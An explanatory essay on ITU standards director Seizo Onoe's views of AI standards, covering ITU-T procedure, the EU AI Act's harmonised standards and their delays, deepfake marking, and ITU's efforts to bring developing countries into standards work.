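# Seizo Onoe on AI standards, regulation and the standardization gap facing developing countries

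## Who Seizo Onoe is and why he thinks standards matter

Seizo Onoe is a Japanese engineer who directs the standards bureau of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to build, use, connect, test or secure a technology. For example, standards define the signals between a phone and a mast and the format of a video file. Since taking office in January 2023, Onoe has argued that artificial intelligence needs technical standards, that they give regulators practical tools, and that they have real value only when poor countries use them as well as rich ones. These views rest on a general argument about how standards create value, which he took from the mobile phone industry.

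### ITU and the director's job

Governments founded ITU in 1865 as a union for telegraph traffic. It is based in Geneva, and its members are 194 states and more than a thousand companies, universities and other bodies. According to *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), ITU's main tasks are to allocate radio frequencies internationally, standardize telecommunications and help developing countries build networks. Each task has its own sector. In the standardization sector, ITU-T, governments, companies and academics write technical standards. Onoe runs ITU-T's secretariat, the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB).

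Member states elect the director. ITU has five elected top officials, while other UN agencies have one elected head, according to ITU's *Election process PP22*. On 13 November 2026, the states re-elected Onoe at a conference in Doha for a second term, from January 2027 to December 2030. He ran unopposed, and the rules don't allow a third term. Japan's communications ministry announced the result the next day, 日本時事新聞 reported. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026), a former US internet policy official, interprets the Doha results as a win for democratic states in a long contest with Russia and China over who should govern the internet.

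The director has less power over the content of standards than such contests might suggest. Under ITU's (2022) rules of procedure, the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), a conference that members hold every four years, sets up the expert groups and appoints their chairs. It can approve, change or reject draft standards, and it reviews the director's report. Onoe's staff edit texts, organise meetings and advise on procedure. Draft working methods that ITU circulated in January 2026 let him decide whether an expert group may meet, within the budget, but none of these powers lets him write or block a standard.

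He can, however, choose whom to bring together. In *国際標準化の動向* ("Trends in international standardization"), a December 2025 lecture, Onoe (尾上, 2026) described how he changed ITU's roundtable for company executives. Firms used to send junior staff, which kept the discussion at a low level, so he required chief officers to attend. He says executives now ask to come.

### How members make a standard

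Work on a standard starts when a member company or government sends a written proposal, called a "contribution", to one of ITU-T's ten study groups. Each group of experts covers a field of technology and divides it into basic projects called "Questions". For each Question, a team of experts led by a rapporteur drafts the text. Working parties coordinate related Questions. For instance, speech, audio and video coding came under one working party, according to ITU's *Standards development*. A Question opens only when several members commit to support the work, so a topic that no member will work on gets no standard, even if the director wants one.

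Once the experts consider a draft mature, the study group or working party gives its "consent" to a final review. Onoe announces the review, and his office posts the text online for four weeks so that states and companies can comment. If nobody raises more than editorial corrections, the draft becomes an ITU-T Recommendation, as ITU-T standards are formally called. Otherwise, experts revise the text and the office posts it for another three weeks. If it still draws comments, it goes back to the next study group meeting. ITU's *Standards approval* credits this fast track, in place since 2001, with cutting approval time by 80 to 90 per cent. Until the mid-1990s, an average standard took about four years to approve and publish. It now takes about two months, not counting the time experts spend drafting. Standards with regulatory implications go through an older, slower process that includes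 formally consulting the member states.

Members decide by consensus, and the chair has some say in what that means. In training slides for study group leaders, ITU (2023) described consensus as a process that ends when the chair concludes that there is general agreement, without a vote or formal opposition. The slides' suggestions for breaking a deadlock include a coffee break and "consensus by exhaustion". Only member states may vote, and the trainers valued a vote mainly as a threat that focuses attention. One objecting member state can stop a standard on the slower approval route, and two can stop one on the fast track. A single state can also move a text from the fast track to the slower route. Companies have none of these powers, although Onoe thinks they make the most significant technical contribution.

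"Voluntary" means that nobody has to follow ITU's Recommendations unless a country adopts them in national law, as ITU explains in its catalogue of more than 6,000 standards in force. A contract can also make them binding on its parties. ITU says compliance is nonetheless high because the standards are good and guarantee that networks connect. ITU is judging the quality of its own work, and it gives no compliance figures. But the need to connect gives telecommunications companies a strong selfish reason to comply, because an operator that ignored the common rules for passing calls between networks would cut its customers off from everyone else's. Onoe described standards as a "voluntary commitment to new ways of working together" in a May 2024 speech, transcribed in Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping a safe and sustainable AI-driven future* (2024).

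### The argument from use, scale and price

Onoe used standards for decades before he oversaw their development. He joined the Japanese telephone company NTT in 1982, moved to its mobile business, NTT DOCOMO, when it began in 1992, and became DOCOMO's chief technology officer in 2012. These dates come from the papers for his second-term candidacy, which ITU's secretary-general circulated (Bogdan-Martin, 2025, *Candidacy for the post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)*). His industry nickname is "father of LTE", after the fourth-generation (4G) mobile standard.

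The fullest account of his thinking in English is *Spreading Standards in Every Corner of the World* (2024), an interview with the Japanese Standards Association (JSA). (Its introduction wrongly says he took office in January 2024; the candidacy papers give January 2023.) He told JSA that he had seen standards as "a kind of powerful tool to be used in business", and that in his industry days he might not have been fully aware of what ITU did.

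Onoe argues that the adoption of a standard reinforces itself. When companies sell products that follow the same standard, those products compete with one another, and the larger common market lowers the cost of making each one. Competition and scale push prices down, lower prices bring in more users, and the larger market gives more companies a reason to adopt the standard. Wider use also produces more feedback, which experts can use to improve the text. Onoe gave a shorter version of this argument to Telecom Review, where he tied it to affordable connections for everyone. In the December 2025 lecture he put his starting point more bluntly, saying that setting a standard has no meaning until companies have implemented and deployed it and it has spread.

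This explains his impatience with standards made for their own sake. He told JSA that he would not deny the merits of every such case, but that he personally did not favour them and would give priority to what industry needs. It also explains why he courts executives, since companies do the deploying and will not bother unless they can earn money from it.

His first election campaign followed the same order of priorities, with four commitments whose initials spell Onoe: Outreach worldwide, New ecosystem, Open and inclusive, Efficient and effective management. Outreach is the goal and the other three are means to it. The papers for his second term still list outreach first and include a promise of "meaningful standards".

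He always cites the mobile phone as evidence. In the first generation, countries ran incompatible systems. By the fourth, the world had converged on LTE, ordinary buyers could afford smartphones, and a phone worked in much the same way almost anywhere. Onoe concedes in the lecture that phones are still expensive for people in developing countries. The history fits his argument well, but it can't show how much of the fall in prices came from the common standard and how much from cheaper chips, which would have arrived anyway. LTE also isn't purely an ITU success, because 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, produced the detailed specifications.

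In the same lecture, Onoe said that the fifth generation of mobile networks (5G) is not a great success so far, and that operators are still debating how to make money from it. Yet 5G has a common worldwide standard, as LTE does, and he expects that unity to last through the sixth generation. In 2017 he had proposed a half-serious "second law", that only even-numbered mobile generations become great successes, and he had hoped that cooperation with other industries would let 5G break it. So a common standard may be necessary for the circle to work, but it isn't sufficient, because customers also have to want what the new product adds.

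### Standards as business deals

Onoe gave a second reason for standards at ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025. "Standards are global business deals," he said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping an AI-driven future* (2025). They record an industry's consensus on the way forward, which gives companies the confidence to keep innovating and investing. He said networking and multimedia already benefit from standards in this way, and AI must too.

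In the JSA interview, the gain comes from selling many compatible products cheaply, but here it comes from knowing in advance what others will do. A chip designer, for example, can spend years on a video decoder because the format will not change halfway through. The phrase "business deals" leaves out the role of governments in ITU-T. They can stop these deals, and at least on the slower route a single government is enough. The phrase also leaves out the inclusive and transparent process, with a voice for everyone, that Onoe called for later in the speech.

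A standard also loses much of its value if it has rival versions. Onoe told JSA that companies dislike nothing more than sending staff to two organisations that turn out to be doing the same task. ITU therefore works with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in a partnership called World Standards Cooperation, and a joint committee resolves overlaps in their work. Onoe's favourite example is video compression. Telecommunications companies needed it to send pictures and makers of recording equipment needed it to store them, so the three bodies wrote the standards together. In *Standards capture consensus on technologies for a better world*, a post for World Standards Day in October 2025, Onoe presented the partnership as the base for work on AI, including a joint AI standards summit in Seoul that December.

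### Does the argument carry over to AI?

ITU had published more than 100 AI standards by May 2024, and in December 2025 Onoe counted over 400 AI-related standards. By his own criterion, these totals are weak evidence of value because they don't measure use. Whether companies will use an AI standard depends a good deal on its purpose.

Suppose a company adopts a standard when *a* + *bn* > *c*(*n*), where *a* is the benefit it would get even if nobody else followed the standard, *n* is the number of others who do, *b* is the extra benefit each of them brings, and *c*(*n*) is the cost, which falls as *n* grows. Onoe's circle requires *n* to have a large effect on whether a company adopts. It does for mobile phones, because *b* is large when a phone that connects to nothing is useless, and *c* drops steeply with mass production.

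Some AI standards look much like this, most clearly those for media coding. AI now helps compress sound and video, and a file compressed by one company's software must open on another company's device. Identity for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, is probably similar. A bank's system has to recognise another company's agent and check who authorised it, so an identity scheme that no other company accepts is of little use. In both cases, companies have a reason to adopt a common standard without being forced to, and Onoe's argument applies with few changes.

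Labels that show where a picture or recording came from are a mixed case. In the December 2025 lecture, Onoe said the trouble with AI was harm that had already begun, namely deepfakes and false information, rather than machines conquering the world. He cited the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, a joint effort of ITU, ISO, IEC and others, as a good example of standards helping to govern AI. A label becomes more useful as more cameras write it and more websites read it, so *b* is positive for honest users. But someone who makes deepfakes to deceive benefits only from leaving the label off.

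Standards on bias and human oversight are less like mobile phone standards. A lending model that treats one group of applicants unfairly connects to the bank's computers just as well as a fair one. If a supplier ignores the standard, nothing stops working, and the customer may never notice. *b* is then close to zero and *a* may be small, so falling costs won't bring adoption as long as they stay above *a*. The costs of human oversight may not fall much anyway, because a large part goes to paying people to check the system's decisions, and the hundredth company to adopt the standard has to pay its reviewers just as the first did.

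Onoe has a partial answer. He told JSA that "standardization" includes guidelines on evaluation methods, and that these too improve with use. A shared test for bias would let a buyer compare two suppliers, which the suppliers' private tests don't allow, so *b* would rise above zero. Testing firms could also compete to run it more cheaply. But a test that suits one country's population and discrimination law may be of little use to a lender in another country, which limits the worldwide scale that his argument relies on. The argument about confidence applies more readily here, because a company can value knowing what others will expect of it even where no two machines have to connect. But someone has to expect the company to follow the standard, which for bias and oversight means customers who insist on it, insurers who factor it into their premiums, or a law that makes ignoring it expensive.

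## Voluntary standards beside binding law: the EU AI Act

Onoe presents standards as a way to support law, not replace it. At ITU's AI Governance Day in Geneva in May 2024, he said that policy and regulation can establish rules, while "technical standards can provide practical tools to uphold these rules" (ITU, *AI Governance Day*). His example was security controls. A privacy law may require a hospital to keep its records safe, and a standard then specifies which controls engineers should install and what inspectors should look for.

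He took a second example from telephone regulation. Regulators who want good service work with companies that specialise in measuring it, and together they write standards that capture "the common understanding between companies and regulators". Such a standard can define a dropped call and how to count one, and the regulator decides how many are too many. Onoe didn't spell out this division of labour, but his example depends on it.

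In practice the two sides cooperate less than this suggests. In its account of a July 2025 roundtable with Onoe, in *AI Standards for Global Impact*, ITU acknowledges that governance and standards "too often evolve in parallel rather than in partnership". The European Union's AI Act is a good test of Onoe's argument because it builds the partnership into law, though he speaks of policy and regulation in general and doesn't name the Act in his known speeches and interviews.

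### How the Act gives standards legal weight

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that influence who gets a job or a loan. It states many of these duties broadly. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail.

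The process behind Article 40 began in May 2023, when the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the texts, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but don't draft. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if it passes, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

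Only that reference gives the standard its legal effect, the "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets whichever of the Act's requirements the standard covers. They can rebut the presumption, but the burden of proof shifts to them.

Under Article 41, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver texts that neglect fundamental rights or otherwise fall short of the request. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. They are harder to depart from than a standard, because a company that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

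EN 18286 is the only standard to have completed the whole process so far. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### What a maker of CV-screening software gains

Recruitment is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. From 2 December 2027, a small company that sells EU employers software for ranking job applications will have to manage risks, examine its training data for bias, keep logs, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system. Fines for non-compliance can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

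If the company follows EN 18286, an authority that doubts its quality management has to show what is wrong with it. Without the standard, the company has to design its own procedures and persuade the authority that they are good enough. It still has to do this for bias and data quality, because no referenced standard covers them yet.

The Act doesn't require an outside audit for recruitment software, so following the standard doesn't spare the company one. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, indicates that among the high-risk uses the Act lists by purpose, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor. The presumption also doesn't protect the company or its customers from discrimination suits by rejected applicants.

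Still, the presumption partly repairs Onoe's argument about adoption where it was weakest, on standards for bias and oversight. In the inequality *a* + *bn* > *c*(*n*), it raises *a*, the benefit that doesn't depend on what other companies do.

Following an ITU-T Recommendation on the same subject would not give the company a presumption of conformity. Under the Act, only standards from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can do that, and only after the Commission has published a reference to them. The company could cite the Recommendation as evidence of good practice, but it would still have to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

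An international standard can still be used to support the Act if a European body adopts it. The Commission says European work relies on international standards where they fit, and CEN has an agreement with ISO for adopting them. But the need to fit is a serious obstacle. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, in 2023. The Commission found that its goals and definitions didn't match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

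Onoe wants standards to help uphold rules, but he also wants a single worldwide standard, and these aims are hard to reconcile here. A standard that follows the wording of one law fits other countries' laws less well, while one general enough for every country may be too loose to prove compliance with any of those laws. Companies that sell worldwide now face two management standards for AI, which is close to the duplication he says they hate. The two overlap, so a company needn't do all the work twice. Countries outside Europe may adopt EN 18286 if they copy the Act, but they would then be using a standard that Europeans wrote for European law.

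### When a voluntary standard binds

A common objection to arrangements like Article 40 is that they make standards voluntary in name only. A small company without lawyers will follow the harmonised standard because every other way of proving compliance costs more and is less certain. The 2026 amendments write this pressure into the law for some products, such as a toy robot with an AI component that stops the motors when a child's finger gets in the way. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it has followed the harmonised standards for that product. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such AI. Otherwise it has to involve an outside assessor.

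In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It annulled the Commission's refusal to give two campaigning organisations free access to four toy safety standards. Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling such texts.

Defenders can reply that companies do have a choice. A company with an unusual design can prove compliance in its own way, which a detailed statute might not allow. I think the two views are compatible, because the standards are not a legal duty, but calling them "voluntary" is misleading about the cost.

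World trade law also limits how far governments can depart from voluntary international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a state that writes mandatory technical rules for products must use relevant international standards as a basis for them, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru won a case against the EU on this ground in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, while a voluntary international food standard allowed Peru's species to carry the name with a qualifier.

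In principle, an ITU-T Recommendation could have the same effect on a country's AI rules. But the exception gives governments considerable room, and it was written for reasons like the Commission's objection that ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals. The agreement also covers goods, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI software provided online. Under the agreement, developing countries also shouldn't be expected to use international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. Still, a government that stays out of ITU-T because ITU-T standards are voluntary may later find that those standards constrain its laws.

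### Questions of rights in a technical committee

Security controls and dropped calls are convenient examples for Onoe because engineers are the right people to ask about them, but bias is a harder case. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 30 of the women might meet its requirements, perhaps because earlier employers trained more men. A CV tool that makes no mistakes would then recommend 50 men and 30 women. It would treat all qualified applicants alike but recommend men at a much higher rate. To recommend 40 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and recommend ten unqualified women.

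A standard can define both measures precisely, but measurement can't show which one an employer ought to satisfy, because that depends on what a society thinks it owes to people whom past employers passed over. The regulator sets the limit for dropped calls, whereas the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and so leaves much of that decision to either the committee or each company.

The Act has some safeguards against leaving such choices to engineers. The Commission reviews each standard before giving it legal effect and can write common specifications if a standard neglects fundamental rights. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness that tries to bring in new participants. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardization, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

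These safeguards haven't ended the dispute. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, received a complaint after the Commission was questioned about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

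Onoe defends the process by describing standardization as "an outcome of public-private collaboration" among many stakeholders, "including governments, regulators, and companies". This counters the charge that companies write the rules alone, but he says less about people affected by an AI system, such as job applicants, who belong to none of the groups he listed. A better arrangement would extend his telephone example to bias, with the committee defining how to measure it and a legislature or court deciding how much is too much.

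### The law that waited for its standards

CEN and CENELEC missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, as Euronews (2025) reported. Parliament backed the amended proposal in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

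The resulting law moved the date for recruitment software and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for both changes. The standards bodies were not solely responsible, because the Parliament and Council also cited late guidance, the slow creation of national authorities and delays to common specifications, the fallback that the Commission could have used once the deadlines for standards had passed.

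Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) shows how far the main texts had come by 10 July 2026 ("prEN" marks a draft):

| Subject | Standard | Status on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved, awaiting publication |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July |
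| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

The standards on bias and data, which matter most to a job applicant, were the furthest behind. By late October, all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. For those models it relies on a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

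Slow standard-setting is a problem well beyond Europe. On a panel with Onoe in July 2025, Amandeep Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy for digital technologies, called the usual standards cycle "not fit for purpose". Onoe acknowledges the pressure, saying of AI's rapid development that "we want to ensure that our standards keep pace". Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, claims that standards move faster than law.

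The AI Act doesn't support this claim. The EU took about 39 months to turn the Commission's April 2021 proposal into a published law. CEN, CENELEC and the Commission took about 41 months to get from the May 2023 request to the first standard with legal effect, which covers one of ten subjects. The EU then amended the Act in less than eight months, partly because the other standards weren't ready.

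In fairness to Lamanauskas, the European drafters had an unusually hard job because they started before the Act was final and had to match its wording. ITU-T's fast track is much quicker, but it starts only once a draft is mature. In the European case, 38 of the 41 months passed before CEN and CENELEC adopted the text. His claim may hold for updating a standard that experts already agree on, but it is doubtful for a new subject on which they don't agree.

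The standards bodies and the Commission have both tried to speed up standardization. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures for the AI Act standards. A year later, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardization in general, intended to make the system faster and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These two aims may conflict, because small companies and consumer groups have few staff to send to meetings, and a shorter schedule gives them less time to read drafts and object.

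Onoe is right that rules need tools, but he doesn't discuss the risk of depending on them. When legislators count on a standard to make a law workable and the standard is late, they may delay the law too. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections, partly because its standards were late.

### Marking deepfakes

The Act and voluntary standards fit together better on deepfakes. Onoe told AI Governance Day that ITU was working on standards "to verify the authenticity and provenance of multimedia content". The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration took on this work and published two papers in July 2025. One maps the existing technical standards, from records of a file's origin to watermarks hidden in the image or sound. The other explains to policymakers and regulators how such standards can support their rules.

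People who make fakes to deceive others have no reason to label them voluntarily. Article 50 of the Act takes that choice away from many of them by requiring companies that supply AI generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form, whatever the user wants. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Generators already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply.

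The duty to mark AI output would achieve little without common formats, because a news site would need a separate detector for each image generator. Article 50 therefore requires marks to be interoperable and robust as far as is technically feasible, and it refers to the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards". The law gives companies a reason to mark their output and the standard lets others read the marks, which is the partnership between law and standards that Onoe described in 2024.

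Neither the law nor the standard will stop a determined forger, who can use a model that adds no mark or may be able to strip the mark from a file. Provenance standards partly address this by letting cameras and newsrooms sign genuine recordings. But signing helps only if viewers learn to suspect unsigned recordings, and most genuine recordings will remain unsigned for years.

The legal link is also looser than for high-risk systems. Article 40's presumption doesn't cover the marking duty, so a company can't use a harmonised standard to shift the burden of proof. The Act relies on codes of practice instead, and the 2026 amendments confirm that these give no presumption either. If the Commission judges a code inadequate, it may lay down common rules itself. It would then have to choose among technical formats, and a format that cameras, generators and websites already shared would be by far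 the easiest to require.

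## Helping developing countries make and use standards

Onoe told JSA that he aims to "have both developing and developed countries use the same standards". ITU has worked towards this for two decades through its Bridging the Standardization Gap programme (BSG). The "standardization gap" is the difference between rich and poor countries in their ability to obtain, apply and help make standards. The governing text is ITU's *Resolution 44* (2024), which members adopted in 2004 and last revised at their assembly in New Delhi in October 2024.

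### What keeps countries out

Taking part is expensive. Study groups usually meet in Geneva for one to two weeks, and in January 2025 three of them met there in the same fortnight, according to ITU (2025), so a country with one expert had to choose between them. APT (2025), the telecommunications organisation for Asia and the Pacific, used a questionnaire to ask what keeps members away from international standards meetings. It offered three ready-made answers: membership fees, lack of resources and having no standardization expert. These are the obstacles APT expected, and the form doesn't show how common each one is.

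A lack of local industry makes the problem worse. Onoe told Telecom Review that ITU's standards work is "driven predominantly by industry players". In countries where no company makes network equipment, companies have little reason to pay an engineer to spend two weeks negotiating standards for it.

Many countries also have no office that combines the views of operators, universities and ministries into a national position. Their delegates can attend meetings but have nothing to propose. In Resolution 44, ITU's members acknowledge this weak coordination. They also say developing countries now take part more, but that their participation is "often limited to the final approval and implementation stages". By then, other delegates have made most of the technical choices.

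ITU-T publishes its standards online for free, while ISO and IEC charge for most of theirs. Language is still an obstacle. ITU translates every standard that goes through its slower approval process, but most standards take the fast track, and it translated only three of those between July 2024 and May 2025. It was testing machine translation for its publications.

To apply a security standard for mobile payments, a regulator needs staff who understand it, national rules that refer to it and a laboratory that can check whether payment apps comply. By February 2025, ITU had recognised only 14 laboratories worldwide as competent to test products against its standards, the same number as five months earlier.

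### Getting a delegate to Geneva

BSG training starts one or two weeks before a meeting's deadline for proposals, when ITU holds online "contribution clinics" on how to prepare and submit them, according to ITU's *Bridging the Standardization Gap*. In the first days of the meeting, newcomers meet the study group's leaders, and later sessions explain working methods and technical issues. From January to March 2025, 288 people attended BSG training, more than half of them at a single joint session.

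The programme also offers travel fellowships, which cover either the journey or daily expenses, so someone else has to pay for the other. A country that owes ITU money can't normally send a fellow. Selectors consider region and gender, but also language skills and past contributions, which favour people who already take part.

Reports from Onoe's office give fellowship figures for uneven periods. The table's first row comes from ITU (2023), the second from a July report (ITU, 2024), the third from the report to the New Delhi assembly (ITU, 2024), and the last from the May 2025 report. The figures in the third row include those in the first two.

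| Period | Requested | Awarded | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to March 2023 (including "e-fellowships") | 136 | 73 | 54% |
| January to June 2024 | 173 | 89 | 51% |
| 2022 to June 2024 | 763 | 318 | 42% |
| January to April 2025 | 162 | 71 | 44% |

Demand for fellowships exceeds supply. African delegates received 32 of the 71 fellowships in early 2025, the most of any region. But rich countries subsidise their experts too. One EU-funded scheme awarded Europeans working on standards 40 fellowships in a single round, worth €319,390 in total, or about €8,000 each, according to StandICT.eu's *Following the Fellows Impact Report, Open Call 8*.

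To help countries prepare proposals, ITU advises governments on setting up a national standardization secretariat, an office that coordinates their positions. It also has 26 regional groups, eight of them for Africa, in which neighbouring countries can agree on a joint proposal before taking it to the full study group. Every region has a group for tariffs and economic policy, which affect what operators pay each other, but no region has one for optical networks or for multimedia, which includes media coding.

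These figures don't show whether any delegate changed a standard. ITU's BSG reports count trainees and fellowships, but not the proposals those people later submit or the number that study groups accept. In Resolution 44, members asked for better measures of effectiveness. In August, ITU (2026) invited them to take part in an evaluation of BSG, which is among the papers for an advisory group meeting in January 2027.

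### From writing standards to using them

Onoe told JSA that involvement in developing standards is important, but that ITU also needs to focus more on how developing countries implement them, for example by supporting people in the field. Under him, ITU has redesigned BSG around two "pillars", development and implementation. His re-election campaign website, *Candidate for the Director of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Bureau*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the new programme and its focus on implementation among his achievements.

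In practice the change has been modest. BSG held more than 50 training events between 2022 and the 2024 assembly, and ITU says they were mainly about developing standards. The implementation pillar mostly brings together projects from elsewhere in ITU, and at least one, the recognition of testing laboratories, began before Onoe took office.

Some of these projects do what he describes. ITU's Digital Financial Services Security Lab tests mobile payment services against ITU's security recommendations and advises regulators in emerging economies. It held 13 clinics between January 2024 and February 2025, with more than 850 participants. Another project helps cities use ITU indicators to measure how "smart" and sustainable they are, and ITU says more than 250 cities do so. These cities are using a standard, although they can measure themselves without improving anything. In Asia and the Pacific,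 an expert group identifies ITU standards that developing countries need a practical guide to apply, according to APT's *Expert Group on Bridging the Standardization Gap (EG BSG)*.

Onoe also wants to reach countries through their universities. He told JSA that people who say to him "There is no industry in my country" still have hopes for their academics, and that he believes ITU "can serve as the IEEE of developing countries". The IEEE is an engineers' association known for its journals and conferences. Onoe added that research needs a route into industry, because he doesn't want "research for the sake of research".

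ITU-T's academic membership grew from 39 institutions in 2012 to 178 in March 2025, but the growth hasn't come mainly from the countries Onoe has in mind. Of the 49 academic members that joined between January 2022 and the 2024 assembly, 18 were Chinese and few if any were African. Resolution 44 invites ITU's Council to consider waiving fees for new academic members from developing countries for up to four years, which might help. Holding events in developing countries also seems to work. When ITU held its academic conference in New Delhi in 2024, most of the more than 140 submissions came from India.

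Helping developing countries use standards may also lead them to take part in writing them. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that stressing use will only make these countries better at adopting rules that others write, though Onoe doesn't put it this way. A paper from ITU (2020) records an assumption that developing countries stay away from standards work because they don't use the standards. If that is right, use comes first. A regulator who has tested 20 payment apps knows where the standard is unclear and has a reason to go to Geneva and say so. And for many technologies, such as optical fibre, a country loses little by adopting a finished text because the physics is the same everywhere.

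This works less well where local conditions matter. Suppose a payment security standard assumes that every customer has a smartphone. A regulator in a country where many people pay by basic phone may discover the problem only when trying to apply the standard. To change it, the regulator must write a proposal, find the money to travel and persuade companies that have already built products to the existing text. These are the same barriers as before, and the last one is now higher. Tests for bias in AI have the same problem because they also depend on the local population.

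Using standards more will give developing countries more influence over them only if lessons from the field reach the study groups. When an implementation project reveals a fault in a standard, ITU could ask the project team for a written proposal at the end and could pay for someone to present it. That would cost little compared with the project.

### Who takes part in AI standards

Sung Hwan Cho, the president of ISO, said in July 2025 that the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had more than 60 participants, more than a third of them from developing countries. He was speaking on a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025).

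It is hard to tell how much influence this reflects. ISO committees have participating members, who must vote, and observers, who can only comment, and Cho didn't separate the two. He didn't name the countries either, so it is unclear whether the count includes China, which would change its meaning considerably. The main problem is that a country that joins and sends nobody adds as much to the total as one that sends 30 experts. Cho gave no figures on attendance, on who edits the drafts or on whose comments the committee accepts, which would be much more informative.

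ITU-T publishes some attendance data, but the data cover all its work, not just AI. The assembly appoints the study groups' vice-chairs partly to represent regions, and Onoe's office reports those who miss meetings. ITU recorded 21 absences at 11 meetings between July 2024 and May 2025, including one for maternity leave. Uzbekistan accounted for five, and vice-chairs from Rwanda, Zambia, Ghana and Argentina also missed meetings. None of the absent vice-chairs came from western Europe, North America or East Asia.

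Travel costs can't fully explain why people miss meetings. Two vice-chairs of the environment study group, from Uzbekistan and the Central African Republic, each missed six meetings between 2022 and 2024, one of them online. Serving as a vice-chair doesn't free anyone from their ordinary job at a ministry, and fellowships don't pay for an employee's time.

### When exporters write and importers adopt

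Developing countries' absence from standards-setting matters most when the companies that write a standard also sell the products it covers. In December 2019, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. It also reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy.

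Standards can gain influence through ordinary government purchasing. A ministry that wants street cameras but has no technical rules of its own may copy an ITU standard into its call for bids. The company that proposed the standard probably already has a product that meets it, while its rivals have to adapt theirs. If the standard also describes what information the system should store about a face, an engineer's design choice can become public policy before parliament has debated privacy.

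In his 2025 post for World Standards Day, Onoe defended the process by saying that all participants' voices are heard and that ITU takes every step by consensus. He made the same promise to Telecom Review in his first year. Consensus gives poor countries real power because one or two objecting states can stop a standard. A handful of African governments could, for example, block a facial recognition standard they disliked.

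But countries have to notice a draft standard before they can object to it. A state that says nothing during the four-week final review doesn't delay the standard. Delegates who don't speak English well are at a further disadvantage. Members resolved in 2024 that ITU should provide interpretation on request at all plenary meetings of study groups and working parties, yet ITU says it normally does so only for closing plenaries. The drafting takes place earlier, in smaller meetings. Consensus therefore protects countries that object, but does little for those that weren't there or couldn't follow the discussion.

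Chinese companies propose standards that suit their products, as European, American, Japanese and Korean companies do, and ITU-T depends on such proposals. Importing countries can also benefit. If several manufacturers follow the same camera standard, a city can replace one supplier with another without rebuilding its system. I think the concern is serious mainly where a standard settles a question about rights that national law should settle, and much less so where it defines a video format.

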